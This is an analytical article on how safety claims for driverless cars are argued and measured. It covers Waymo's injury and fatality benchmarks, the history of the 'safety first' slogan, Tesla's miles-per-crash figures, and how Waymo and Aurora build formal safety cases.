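In December 2025 Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" in a New York Times essay. Researchers sometimes end a medical trial early because the treatment is working so well that it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo. Slotkin thought the evidence on AVs had reached a similar point, and that there was "a public health imperative" to expand them quickly. The venture capital firm a16z made the same comparison, calling human driving "a placebo" and self-driving "the drug."

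*AI vs. Human Drivers*, a post from the same month by the security expert Bruce Schneier, presents Slotkin's essay alongside the opposite argument, from a co-author of the forthcoming book *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*. The co-author wrote that if a new drug had been associated with as many deaths as AV testing, someone would have halted the trial and investigated. A drug company could not excuse the deaths by observing that cancer kills people anyway. Schneier found both arguments compelling.

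The second objection is weaker than it looks. Patients often die in cancer trials, and monitors compare deaths among those who get the drug with deaths among those who don't. They stop the trial for harm if the treated patients do worse. But the objection is partly right, because investigators also examine each unexpected death to find out whether the drug caused it, however good the average result is.

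Slotkin's analogy has different problems. A trial assigns patients at random, fixes its stopping rules before it starts, and usually has an independent committee review the results. Waymo chooses where its cars drive, and it calculates and publishes the comparison itself. These weaknesses are serious, but the size of the effect matters too. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, the human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to produce an apparent 82 percent reduction in injury crashes, which would be a very large error.

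There is no such margin for deaths because, according to Waymo, its cars have not driven enough miles. A monitoring committee might therefore stop this trial on the evidence about injuries, while advocates of expansion talk mostly about saving lives.

Calling human driving a "placebo" is also wrong, because speed limits, road design and the cars people buy change how safe it is. Autonomous vehicles should be compared with the best that a city could do by other means. Cheap and pleasant robotaxis could also increase the amount of driving, whereas a drug does not usually make people catch the disease more often. If deaths per mile fell by 20 percent and total miles rose by 25 percent, the same number of people would die. Zipper reports Koopman's view that civilized countries count deaths per person for this reason.

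### "Safety First"

Companies' public responses to incidents have hardly changed. *AV Industry's Safety-First Motto Invites Pushback, Backfire*, by Yoshida, a journalist who covers the industry, lists some incidents from a single April. They include a robotaxi that a flood swept away in San Antonio and another that workers chased through a construction zone in Nashville. She found that the company involved said in every press report that safety was its top priority, but seldom explained what had gone wrong or what it would do about it.

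Peter Norton, a historian of technology at the University of Virginia, told Yoshida and Koopman in a podcast that the Chicago and North Western Railway coined the slogan "Safety First" in 1910. Railroads were under pressure over the number of people they injured and killed, and Norton thinks they used the slogan to divert attention from that record. Safety campaigns spread through workplaces and then to the public, with the message that people run over by a locomotive or crushed by a machine should have been paying attention.

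Workplace posters showed Otto Nobetter, a cartoon worker carelessly sawing off his own arm. Automotive interests persuaded cities to run campaigns featuring "Jay Walker", a character too stupid to cross a street. Koopman sees the same focus on foolish people in "the nut behind the wheel", an old joke about bad drivers. He objects that potential victims already have every reason to be careful, and little control over the machines and streets around them.

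Norton calls "safety first" a "shiftable" slogan because people on opposite sides can use it. A skeptic could turn it against carmakers by asking why, if safety really came first, cities were restricting pedestrians and not the motorists who were killing them. Carmakers became alarmed in the 1920s and dropped the slogan. According to Norton, they said explicitly that it had become too dangerous for them. It stayed out of fashion in the car industry until AV companies revived it.

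The parallel is imperfect because the old campaigns told the public to be careful, while an AV company that says "safety first" is describing itself. The careless human driver in Cruise's advertisement is a closer parallel to Jay Walker. But the slogan's meaning is as easy to shift as it was a century ago. Yoshida, who writes that "when you're pitching perfection, the imperfect is news," suggests that reporters ask companies how the slogan fits with their cars passing stopped school buses, and with their refusal to pause during school hours when a school district asked.

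Koopman thinks the slogan is also false. He points out in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority* that no chief executive will bankrupt a company for a slight gain in safety, and that few passengers would pay $1,000 for a ride that is marginally safer than a $20 one. Investors have put about $100 billion into the industry and want a return. He does not blame them for this, but he argues that because everyone knows it, each repetition of the slogan after an embarrassing incident makes the company less believable. In June 2023, Cruise's safety page carried an extreme version, "Safety never takes a backseat," which the company toned down after the serious crashes of that fall.

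He would replace the slogan with a commitment: "We are committed to transparently meeting the safety requirements of all our stakeholders." The stakeholders include cities and other road users as well as passengers. A company would find out what each of them needs, choose a measure and a threshold for each need, and publish the results, good or bad. Besides crash rates, the measures would cover things that crash rates miss, such as how often the cars break traffic rules without hitting anyone, or block a fire station. Once the company met all the thresholds, it could openly weigh further safety against profit.

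A reader commenting on the essay found the sentence too long and too specific, and thought it "smells of corporate speak". The reader added that people in aviation also say "safety first", and have a culture of reporting mistakes and learning from them. But that culture depends on pilots and others close to the operation, the people AV companies are removing.

The complaint about style is fair, since Koopman's sentence is not memorable. That may not matter much, because a company mainly needs such a statement after an incident, when it could give an explanation instead of a motto. Yoshida and Koopman propose that the company state the specific cause, describe the steps it is taking, and publish a record of whether they work. This would also be easier to check than a commitment to stakeholders.

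The word "all" in Koopman's formula creates a harder problem. Suppose a school district requires robotaxis to stay off the road during school hours, and the company thinks this is excessive. If the requirement binds the company, any one stakeholder can stop the service. If it does not, the company decides whose requirements count, and the new commitment could become as empty as the old slogan. Someone outside the company, presumably a regulator, would have to settle such disputes.

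### Did the goalposts move?

The dates below show when each version was prominent, and most of them are still in use.

| Version | Promise | Evidence that could refute it | Who had to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-elimination of crashes (about 2010 to 2018) | AVs will end most or all crashes | Frequent crashes once AVs are common, and little before then | Companies offered reasoning; skeptics had to find the flaw in it |
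| A future technology that will save lives (2017 on) | Safer roads, with no rate or date | Almost none | Skeptics had to show that the benefit would never come |
| "Humans are terrible drivers" (2023) | Cars "designed to save lives" will replace bad drivers | Deaths per mile for both, which needs far more than a million AV miles | Regulators had to justify delay |
| Already safer than human drivers (2023 on) | Fewer injury crashes per mile than a human benchmark | Crash reports and mileage, or a fairer benchmark | The company has to publish data; outsiders have to check it |
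| Medical trial (late 2025 on) | Expansion saves lives now, so delay costs lives | No fall in deaths per mile, or enough extra driving to cancel it | Anyone who wants to slow expansion has to justify it |

A critic can read these revisions as a series of retreats. The industry first talked about preventing deaths and ending crashes, and when neither was close, it switched to whatever measures favored it. Cruise counted collisions to which its car was the primary contributor. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, and Zipper notes that human data is more likely to be incomplete for that category. The industry still kept talking about lives saved, and the burden of proof kept shifting toward regulators and skeptics.

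A defender would answer that nobody could measure the technology's safety in 2015, and that companies replaced forecasts with results as soon as they had some. The results are also closer to the early promises than this history might suggest. Urmson predicted that the technology would prevent most deaths and injuries. On the streets where Waymo operates, its cars have so far been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. That reduction is larger than the 72 percent that the industry's own coalition derived in 2020, and far larger than the one-third in the insurance institute's model. Waymo has also published the mileage and crash lists that outsiders would need to refute its claims.

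The defender is largely right about injuries, at least for Waymo, whose claim became narrower and easier to test and has held up well so far. The critic is right about deaths, which remain the most persuasive part of the public argument and have the least evidence behind them. The medical-trial argument is a step backward because its call for action on deaths rests on a result about injuries.

Better evidence on deaths may not be far off. Once Waymo's fleet has grown fivefold, a year of its driving would involve about 11 deaths at the average American rate, but only about two if its cars reduce deaths as much as they seem to reduce injuries. A fleet no safer than average would have roughly a 1 in 800 chance of two or fewer deaths. The average American rate includes drunk drivers and driving outside cities, so it is a lenient standard for autonomous cars on city streets, and a company would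 have to choose a fairer one. It could announce that standard and the mileage now, before it knows the result, as Koopman asked the industry to do in 2023.

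## How the "safer than a human driver" figure is calculated

Waymo's claim of 82 percent fewer injury crashes comes from comparing two rates. Through June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with no human driver. Its human benchmark, the crash rate of people driving in the same places, was 3.77. Since 0.67 is 18 percent of 3.77, the reduction is 82 percent. Each choice about which crashes and miles to count on either side can move the result by several percentage points.

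### Which crashes count

Waymo counts its crashes using the reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under the Standing General Order. A company must report a crash if the automation was on within 30 seconds of it. Until 2025 the order covered almost any physical contact, and one company reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Waymo estimates that in 41 percent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by 1 mph or more.

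People don't report minor bumps to the police, and they don't report many worse crashes either. NHTSA estimates that 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

NHTSA's third amendment to the order, issued in April 2025 and effective that June, narrowed the gap between company reports and police records by setting a minimum for property damage close to the one for human drivers. The advocacy group Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the new version dropped some reporting requirements and did little about companies that underreport. The rules may change again, because NHTSA's 2026 notice *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* requests approval to reinstate the data collection for three years with modifications.

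NHTSA designed the order to find defects, and it is awkward to use for crash rates. The order still does not require companies to report their mileage, so outsiders can calculate a national crash rate for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage, but not for its competitors. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), whose paper *Rise of the machines* is the source of the insurance institute's 68 percent figure, first had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate crashes.

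Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, points out that Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "None" for 2021 to 2024 therefore gets 455 Waymo crashes and only one from any other company. Tows are also a poor measure of crash severity, because companies tow an AV whenever it cannot resume driving itself. A tow truck took away only the AV in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159, even though the AV is usually the one that gets hit.

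Waymo avoids most of these problems by comparing only crashes with more serious outcomes, which both kinds of record are likely to include. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
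| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault, and it counts injuries to anyone involved, inside its car or not. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, 93 percent below the benchmark estimate of about 93 for human drivers.

Waymo's figure leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records also leave out human drivers whose cars were not touched. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) calls this one of the most dramatic crashes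 Waymo had recently reported, but the figure excludes it because nothing touched the Waymo. The exclusion makes for a fair comparison, but AVs that stop in odd places may cause more of these crashes than people do, and this method would not detect them.

### Building the human benchmark

The human benchmark should be the number of vehicles in crashes per mile driven, because a company records every crash involving its own cars. The easiest mistake is to use the number of crashes per mile instead, which counts a collision between two cars only once. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles. In 2022, Americans had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles crashed per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look more than 70 percent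 worse if someone compared it with the lower number.

Waymo starts with state crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and removes freeway driving and all vehicles except passenger vehicles. Dense neighborhoods have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, and robotaxis drive where riders request them, so Waymo weights each small area of the map by how much its own cars drive there. For injuries only, it also corrects for unreported crashes. If 32 percent go unreported, police have records of 68 of every 100, so the true rate is 100/68, or 1.47, times the recorded rate.

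The adjustment for place matters far more in San Francisco than anywhere else. The insurance institute calculated its own human injury rates for whole urban areas, without weighting them by where Waymo drives or correcting for unreported crashes. The last column below shows those rates multiplied by 1.47 to make them comparable.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury-crash rate | Waymo's benchmark | Institute's human rate × 1.47 |
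|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.87 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.09 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | Not studied |

The two benchmarks are nearly the same in Phoenix and Los Angeles, which is good evidence that Waymo did not inflate its benchmarks there. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times the institute's. A higher benchmark is reasonable, because the institute's area includes suburbs, while Waymo's cars do much of their driving in the dense city, where crashes are more frequent. But the San Francisco benchmark strongly affects the overall result, because the city accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles and 54 percent of the injury crashes it expects of human drivers. If the institute's corrected rate were the right one there, the overall reduction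 would be 71 percent instead of 82 percent.

### How certain the percentages are

Even a perfect benchmark would leave some uncertainty, because crashes happen partly by chance. Waymo models its crash counts with a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for rare, independent events. The standard deviation of such a count is roughly its square root. For 183 injury crashes that is about 13.5, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 157 to 212. Compared with the 1,024 expected crashes, that is a reduction of 79 to 85 percent.

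With only three crashes, the interval for serious injuries is much wider in relative terms, from 0.6 to 8.8. But human drivers would have had 58, so even the upper end of the interval is a reduction of about 85 percent. A large effect can be clear after only a few crashes, which is why Waymo could report significant results for injuries long before it could draw any conclusions about deaths.

These intervals account only for chance, not for possible error in the benchmark or uncertainty in the 32 percent correction. Waymo says this uncertainty is hard to quantify because NHTSA's estimate combines several sources.

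### Other studies of the same cars

Waymo's peer-reviewed papers use essentially the method above. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles through October 2023, and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. A second paper, covering 56.7 million miles, divided the crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

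The insurance institute's researchers accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor crashes from the AV count, rather than by raising the human rate. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police "absent expensive automation sensors and prominent names printed on the sides of vehicles". Two of the three researchers had to agree. They judged only 22 percent of the crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable. They counted the doubtful cases, which raises the AV crash rate.

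On that basis, Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, close to Waymo's figure of 82 percent. This agreement is more persuasive than repeating the same method would be, because one method adjusts the human data and the other adjusts Waymo's. The difference in all reportable crashes varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, where the institute's benchmark is probably too low. It was slightly higher in Austin, where the figure is based on two Waymo crashes.

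Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, worked with Waymo to compare third-party liability claims, in which someone else demands payment for damage or injury, with claims against human drivers in the same zip codes. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found a 76 percent lower rate of property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that its rate of property-damage claims was 88 percent lower and its rate of bodily-injury claims 92 percent lower.

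Liability claims also reflect blame more closely than crash rates do. A driver who rear-ends a stopped robotaxi has little reason to claim against it, but Waymo's crash rate includes that collision. Claims can still mislead, because people may be more or less willing to claim against a large company than against an individual driver. The larger study covers less than a tenth of the miles Waymo had driven by June 2026.

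### The objections

The human benchmark covers everyone on the road, including drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it uses this benchmark because it is measuring its effect on the status quo, and because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. In simulations, Waymo does compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. The choice probably matters little for injuries. In the institute's 2020 study, about 10 percent of crashes involved an incapacitated driver, and removing that share from the benchmark lowers Waymo's reduction from 82 to 80 percent. Removing distracted drivers would lower it further, by an unknown amount. The choice matters more for deaths, about a third of which involve impaired driving.

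A comparison with professional drivers would be useful, but Waymo says there is no public data to support one across a wide range of outcomes. The choice of human benchmark can change the result. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), an early study, used mileage and crash data for Uber drivers in San Francisco as its benchmark. Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of the human drivers, but Cruise's was significantly higher, the opposite of what Cruise had advertised using its own benchmark.

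Waymo's cars are newer than the average human-driven car, and modern features such as automatic braking prevent crashes whoever is driving. To account for this, the second Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for injury, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

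About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's reportable crashes had nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Jang used a seat-belt field in the federal reports to identify the empty cars. Among driverless crashes above a severity threshold, someone was injured in 14 percent of those with an empty AV and 44 percent of those with an occupied one, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. Jang estimates that occupancy accounts for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity between AVs and human drivers.

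If every AV had been occupied, Jang's shares imply about 1.56 times as many injury crashes, which would cut Waymo's reduction from 82 to about 72 percent. This figure is rough because Jang's data cover all companies and only 2021 to 2024. The adjustment makes sense for judging whether the software drives better than a person, since the benefit of empty seats doesn't come from better driving. That benefit should still count when estimating how many people get hurt on the road, provided the empty cars are not adding traffic.

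Waymo's crash rate is compared with that of human drivers in the same five areas, who also see little snow, and the comparison leaves out freeway miles for both. It may still be skewed by which streets the cars use. In the institute's study, nearly half of the Waymo crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, against 8 percent of the human ones. If the cars drive more on the quieter streets within each neighborhood, weighting the benchmark by neighborhood won't correct for it. The benchmark also makes no adjustment for time of day, which may make Waymo look worse. Driving late at night is more dangerous, and 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27 percent of the human ones.

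Waymo's software keeps changing, but the company pools all its driverless miles. It responds that recent miles make up most of the total, which is correct, since it had driven 127 million miles by September 2025 and more than twice that by the following June. The injury reduction was 82 percent both at the end of 2025 and six months and 100 million miles later.

The pooled crash rate is reassuring about the average, but it would be slow to reveal a bad software release. Waymo's cars drive 3.9 million miles a week and are in two or three injury crashes in that time, most of which other people cause. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Among the crashes in which the Waymo made contact, responsibility was mixed or unclear in only four. If an update doubled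 the crashes to which Waymo's own driving contributes, the total might rise by about 5 percent, which would be indistinguishable from random variation for a long time.

Waymo's own researchers calculate the published reductions, and three of the six people who wrote the first Swiss Re paper also co-wrote Waymo's own papers. Waymo argues that the papers passed peer review and that outsiders can repeat the work from its published data. The insurance institute has now repeated much of the work independently.

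But the institute still relied on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions. The descriptions are a more plausible source of bias, because the mileage would have to be wrong by a factor of more than five to erase the injury advantage. Jang used a language model to determine from the companies' descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. Structured data on points of contact showed the AV as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Human readers may do better, but a judgment about responsibility based on a company's account deserves less confidence than a count of deployed airbags.

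The table shows what happens to the 82 percent figure under each change that the evidence allows one to estimate.

| Change to the calculation | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Leave out crashes involving incapacitated human drivers | 80% |
| Do not correct for unreported human crashes | 74% |
| Count as if every Waymo carried someone | 72% |
| Use the institute's corrected human rate for San Francisco | 71% |
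| All four at once | About 25% |

The last row is much too harsh on Waymo, because people leave injury crashes unreported and dense city streets are more dangerous than suburban ones. It is still useful as a limit, since Waymo would do better than human drivers even then.

Waymo's strongest result is for airbag deployments. Empty seats don't affect it, because an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo does not correct the human figure for unreported crashes, which probably biases the comparison against its own cars. San Francisco also contributes only 36 percent of the expected crashes, instead of 54 percent, and the reduction in airbag crashes is still 82 percent.

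A popular version of the injury result claims more than the calculation shows. In September 2026, Waymo announced that "the data is unequivocal" and that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. The 841 is the difference between expected and actual injury crashes, assuming one injured person per crash. It also assumes that people would otherwise have driven all 271 million miles. But nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven empty, and a private car does not drive itself to its next passenger. If people would have driven only half the distance, they would have had about 512 injury crashes, and the number of injuries avoided would be about 330, which is still large.

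### Deaths

At the 2025 death rate, Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 272 million miles without a death. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, but at least one death had occurred in those miles.

At least three fatal crashes have involved its cars, and in each the Waymo was a minor participant:

- In January 2025, a Tesla traveling at about 95 mph struck stopped vehicles at a San Francisco intersection, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, according to *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*.
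- In September 2025, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned off the road to park. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in the hospital, according to Understanding AI.
- In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reported from police.

The fleet had two deaths by June 2026, so under the RAND method it would need about 572 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. But that benchmark counts deaths, while the fleet's figure counts every fatal crash it was in. The institute's data provide a better benchmark, the rate at which human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in fatal crashes off the freeway. They were in 4,895 such crashes over 222 billion miles,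 or 2.2 per 100 million miles, which is twice the national death rate.

At that rate, people driving Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have been in about six fatal crashes. Waymo's cars were in at least two. If the cars were as dangerous as those human drivers, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6 percent. This suggests that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes, but the evidence falls just short of the usual 5 percent standard. The fleet would meet that standard at about 286 million miles if it still had only two fatal crashes.

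The third death moves that threshold to about 350 million miles, which Waymo probably passed late in 2026 if its pace held. A fourth would move it to about 415 million. These figures depend on a count of deaths that may be incomplete and a benchmark dominated by Los Angeles. The benchmark also covers all human drivers, including impaired ones. If excluding impaired drivers removed a third of fatal crashes, the expected number of deaths by June 2026 would fall from six to four, and two deaths would no longer be strong evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers.

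Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report deaths separately, so it cites simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for crashes that involve speeding or drunk driving, but they cannot include deaths that the software might cause where a human driver would have had no trouble.

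This matters for positive risk balance, the condition that an autonomous fleet causes no more harm per mile than comparable human driving. One test is whether the top of the fleet's confidence interval lies below the human benchmark at each level of severity. Waymo passes for injuries and for serious injuries, and the result for deaths is borderline. But crash rates include crashes that the fleet was involved in and did not cause. None of the three fatal crashes looks like one that a human driver in the Waymo's position would have avoided.

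In the institute's data, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human-driven cars did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. Some critics suspect that AVs brake so abruptly that other drivers hit them. The 40 percent figure is uncertain, because its interval just includes no difference, but it doesn't support the idea that Waymo's driving makes such crashes more common overall.

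Being safer on average also does not establish that a vehicle is safer for every group of road users. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of reportable crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher than the human rate. There were only three such crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 60 percent lower than the human rate to more than three times as high. Waymo's later data are much more informative and clearly point to a lower rate than for human drivers, with 9 cyclist-injury crashes against 65 expected.

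### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla's best-known safety figures resemble Waymo's, but they measure how far customers drove between crashes while using Autopilot, the company's older driver assistance system. Tesla published these figures quarterly for years. In the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, compared with one for about every 702,000 miles for American drivers generally.

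Most of the criticism concerned road type. Drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, where people driving by hand also crash far less often per mile, while the national figure includes city streets. Tesla counted crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another active restraint, whereas the national figure came from broader crash statistics. Teslas were also newer than the average car. When the transportation researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for road type and driver age, Autopilot's advantage over Teslas driven by hand largely disappeared.

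In November 2025 Tesla partly addressed this with new figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It separated highways from other roads and major collisions from minor ones, explained its definitions, and added a comparison with manually driven Teslas. Its main figure was about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver.

As a rate, that is 86 percent fewer major collisions, which sounds like Waymo's result. This kind of comparison is harder to read in miles per crash. Adding 250,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by 25 percent when the starting figure is 750,000, but by half when it is 250,000.

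The bigger problem is that a person was supervising the software. When it makes a mistake and the driver grabs the wheel in time, there is no crash, and the miles count toward the record. The figure may show that a careful driver with the software is safer than an average driver without it, but it can't show how often the software would crash alone, which is the question for a robotaxi. Outsiders also can't learn much from Tesla's robotaxi crashes. The company reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March, according to Understanding AI, but it redacted almost everything important about its crashes, including the descriptions of what happened.

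## How a formal safety case is built and who can check it

Crash statistics cover only past driving, but before a company releases new software or opens in a new city, it has to decide whether its cars will be safe enough. Several developers now organize that decision as a safety case. Waymo uses its crash data afterwards to check whether its pre-launch predictions were right, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

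### Claims, arguments and evidence

Nobody can test a top claim as broad as "this robotaxi service is acceptably safe", so a safety case divides it into sub-claims, and divides those again, until a test report, an analysis or a driving record can support each one. The argument explains why the sub-claims, if they are all true, are enough to establish the claim above them. The safety case also states its assumptions, including the roads, weather and times of day that the software can handle, which engineers call its operational design domain.

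A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. It can count against a claim (a car did something the claim says it won't do), the evidence (the simulator renders rain poorly) or the reasoning (every sub-claim is true, but one of the hazards was left out). The last kind is the hardest to find because nothing in the document is false.

Many authors draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols that *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) describes, though the reasoning matters more than the diagram. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates the argument from the safety case as a whole, which also includes the documents that the argument cites. Carmakers used to rely on collecting the documents that their standards require, but *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) calls this insufficient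 for automated driving. Even a large set of passed tests doesn't explain why those were the right tests to run.

### What "safe" means in the top claim

The usual top claim is absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that no identifiable, unacceptable hazard remains unaddressed. The phrase comes from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, which defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". A companion standard, ISO 21448, extends the idea to systems that work as designed but can't cope with a situation. In practice, engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and severe the harm from each would be, and reduce each risk until none is unreasonable (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*).

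Positive risk balance, the comparison with human driving, is a different test. A fleet that halved road deaths but regularly blocked fire engines could pass it and still pose an unreasonable risk that its engineers would have to fix. Conversely, engineers might judge each of many small risks acceptable even though together they made the car less safe than a human driver, since ISO 26262 does not explicitly require anyone to add them up. Koopman and Widen point out that Waymo and Cruise relied mainly on positive risk balance in their public messages, while NHTSA has historically acted on patterns of failure without asking whether a vehicle is safer overall. A company can therefore answer a regulator's complaint about one hazard with a true claim about average safety that does not resolve the complaint.

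UL 4600, a safety standard written for AVs, requires a safety case and gives long lists of things to consider in writing one. It counts damage to property and the environment as well as injuries, and strongly recommends adding up the risks for the whole vehicle. It does not dictate a format or set a pass mark. It defines a vehicle as safe if the remaining risk is acceptable, and leaves the safety case to determine what is acceptable. Koopman, who led the drafting of the standard, and Widen acknowledge that this gives latitude to whoever writes the safety case. Some latitude is unavoidable because one standard has to cover both a slow shuttle and a highway truck, but a skeptical reader should check how the company defines "safe" before looking at the evidence.

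### Waymo's approach

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo argues for the absence of unreasonable risk, and sorts hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioral hazards come from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. Operational hazards come from running a service, such as a malicious person getting into a car.

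For each group, Waymo sets acceptance criteria, which are conditions for judging the remaining risk acceptable. To find gaps in the criteria for driving behavior, the authors compare them along five dimensions:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether Waymo's car started the conflict or responded to someone else's mistake
- whether the skill involved is obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
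- whether the system is working normally or has a fault
- whether the criterion applies to single events or to overall rates

Waymo's simulated comparisons with an attentive, sober driver cover only conflicts that other road users start, so another method has to cover those that Waymo's own cars start.

Each criterion then needs two sub-claims, one that the criterion is reasonable and another that credible evidence shows the cars meet it. It makes sense to separate these because a car can pass a test that is too easy. Waymo writes the argument in tables, with columns for evidence, limitations and counterarguments, and has to explain why it rejected the alternatives.

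*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before a release. They include cybersecurity, predicted collision rates, improper stops, compliance with traffic rules, and monitoring of cars in service. The specialist responsible for each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can also limit the fleet's mileage, favor some cities over others, or introduce the software gradually.

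It is unclear how much one bad result matters. The 2023 paper indicated that missing a target would delay approval. In 2025 the company's researchers wrote that no criterion formally outranks the others and that a single failing indicator seldom establishes unreasonable risk, although single events have blocked releases. An outsider can't tell how poorly a release would have to follow traffic rules for the board to refuse it.

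### Aurora's approach

Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, groups its safety claims under five principles in its *Driverless Safety Report 2025*: the truck drives proficiently, it fails safely, the company keeps improving it, the operation can withstand threats such as cyberattacks, and the company itself is trustworthy. The last principle matters because a truck could pass every test even if the company ignored its own engineers.

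Aurora keeps one master list of claims and selects from it for each use. Aurora (2022) gives about 200 claims for driving with a human operator aboard, almost 500 without one, and about 550 when a customer owns and runs the driverless trucks. With an operator aboard, much of the case concerns how the company hires and trains that person and whether they can take control in time. Without an operator, a much larger number of claims about the truck and its support replace these. Aurora assigns each claim to a team that has to produce evidence for it, and a board of senior leaders and executives approves the finished case, attaches conditions or postpones the launch. In early 2025 Aurora was close to completing its first driverless case, for the route between Dallas and Houston, and it has since completed driverless cases for several releases.

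Waymo mostly built its safety case from testing methods it already used. The document therefore stays close to what its engineers do, but a hazard that none of those methods examines could go unnoticed. Aurora works in the opposite direction, starting with the claims and then looking for evidence. This makes a missing claim easier to spot, but a team whose job is to support a claim has little reason to look for evidence against it.

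### One claim: the car stops for a school bus

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. Suppose a company claims that its car stops for such a bus and waits until the lights go off. A simple version of the case could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The company has translated each state's rule into requirements for the software | Legal review; a test for each requirement | States differ on whether oncoming traffic must stop on a divided road |
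| The car recognizes the bus and its lights | Recorded encounters; trials on a closed track | Low sun, or a van hiding the lights |
| The car stops and stays stopped | Simulation; road tests | A remote worker wrongly tells the car that it may proceed |
| The company detects any failure and acts on it | Vehicle logs; records of past responses | The car can't log a bus that it did not recognize |

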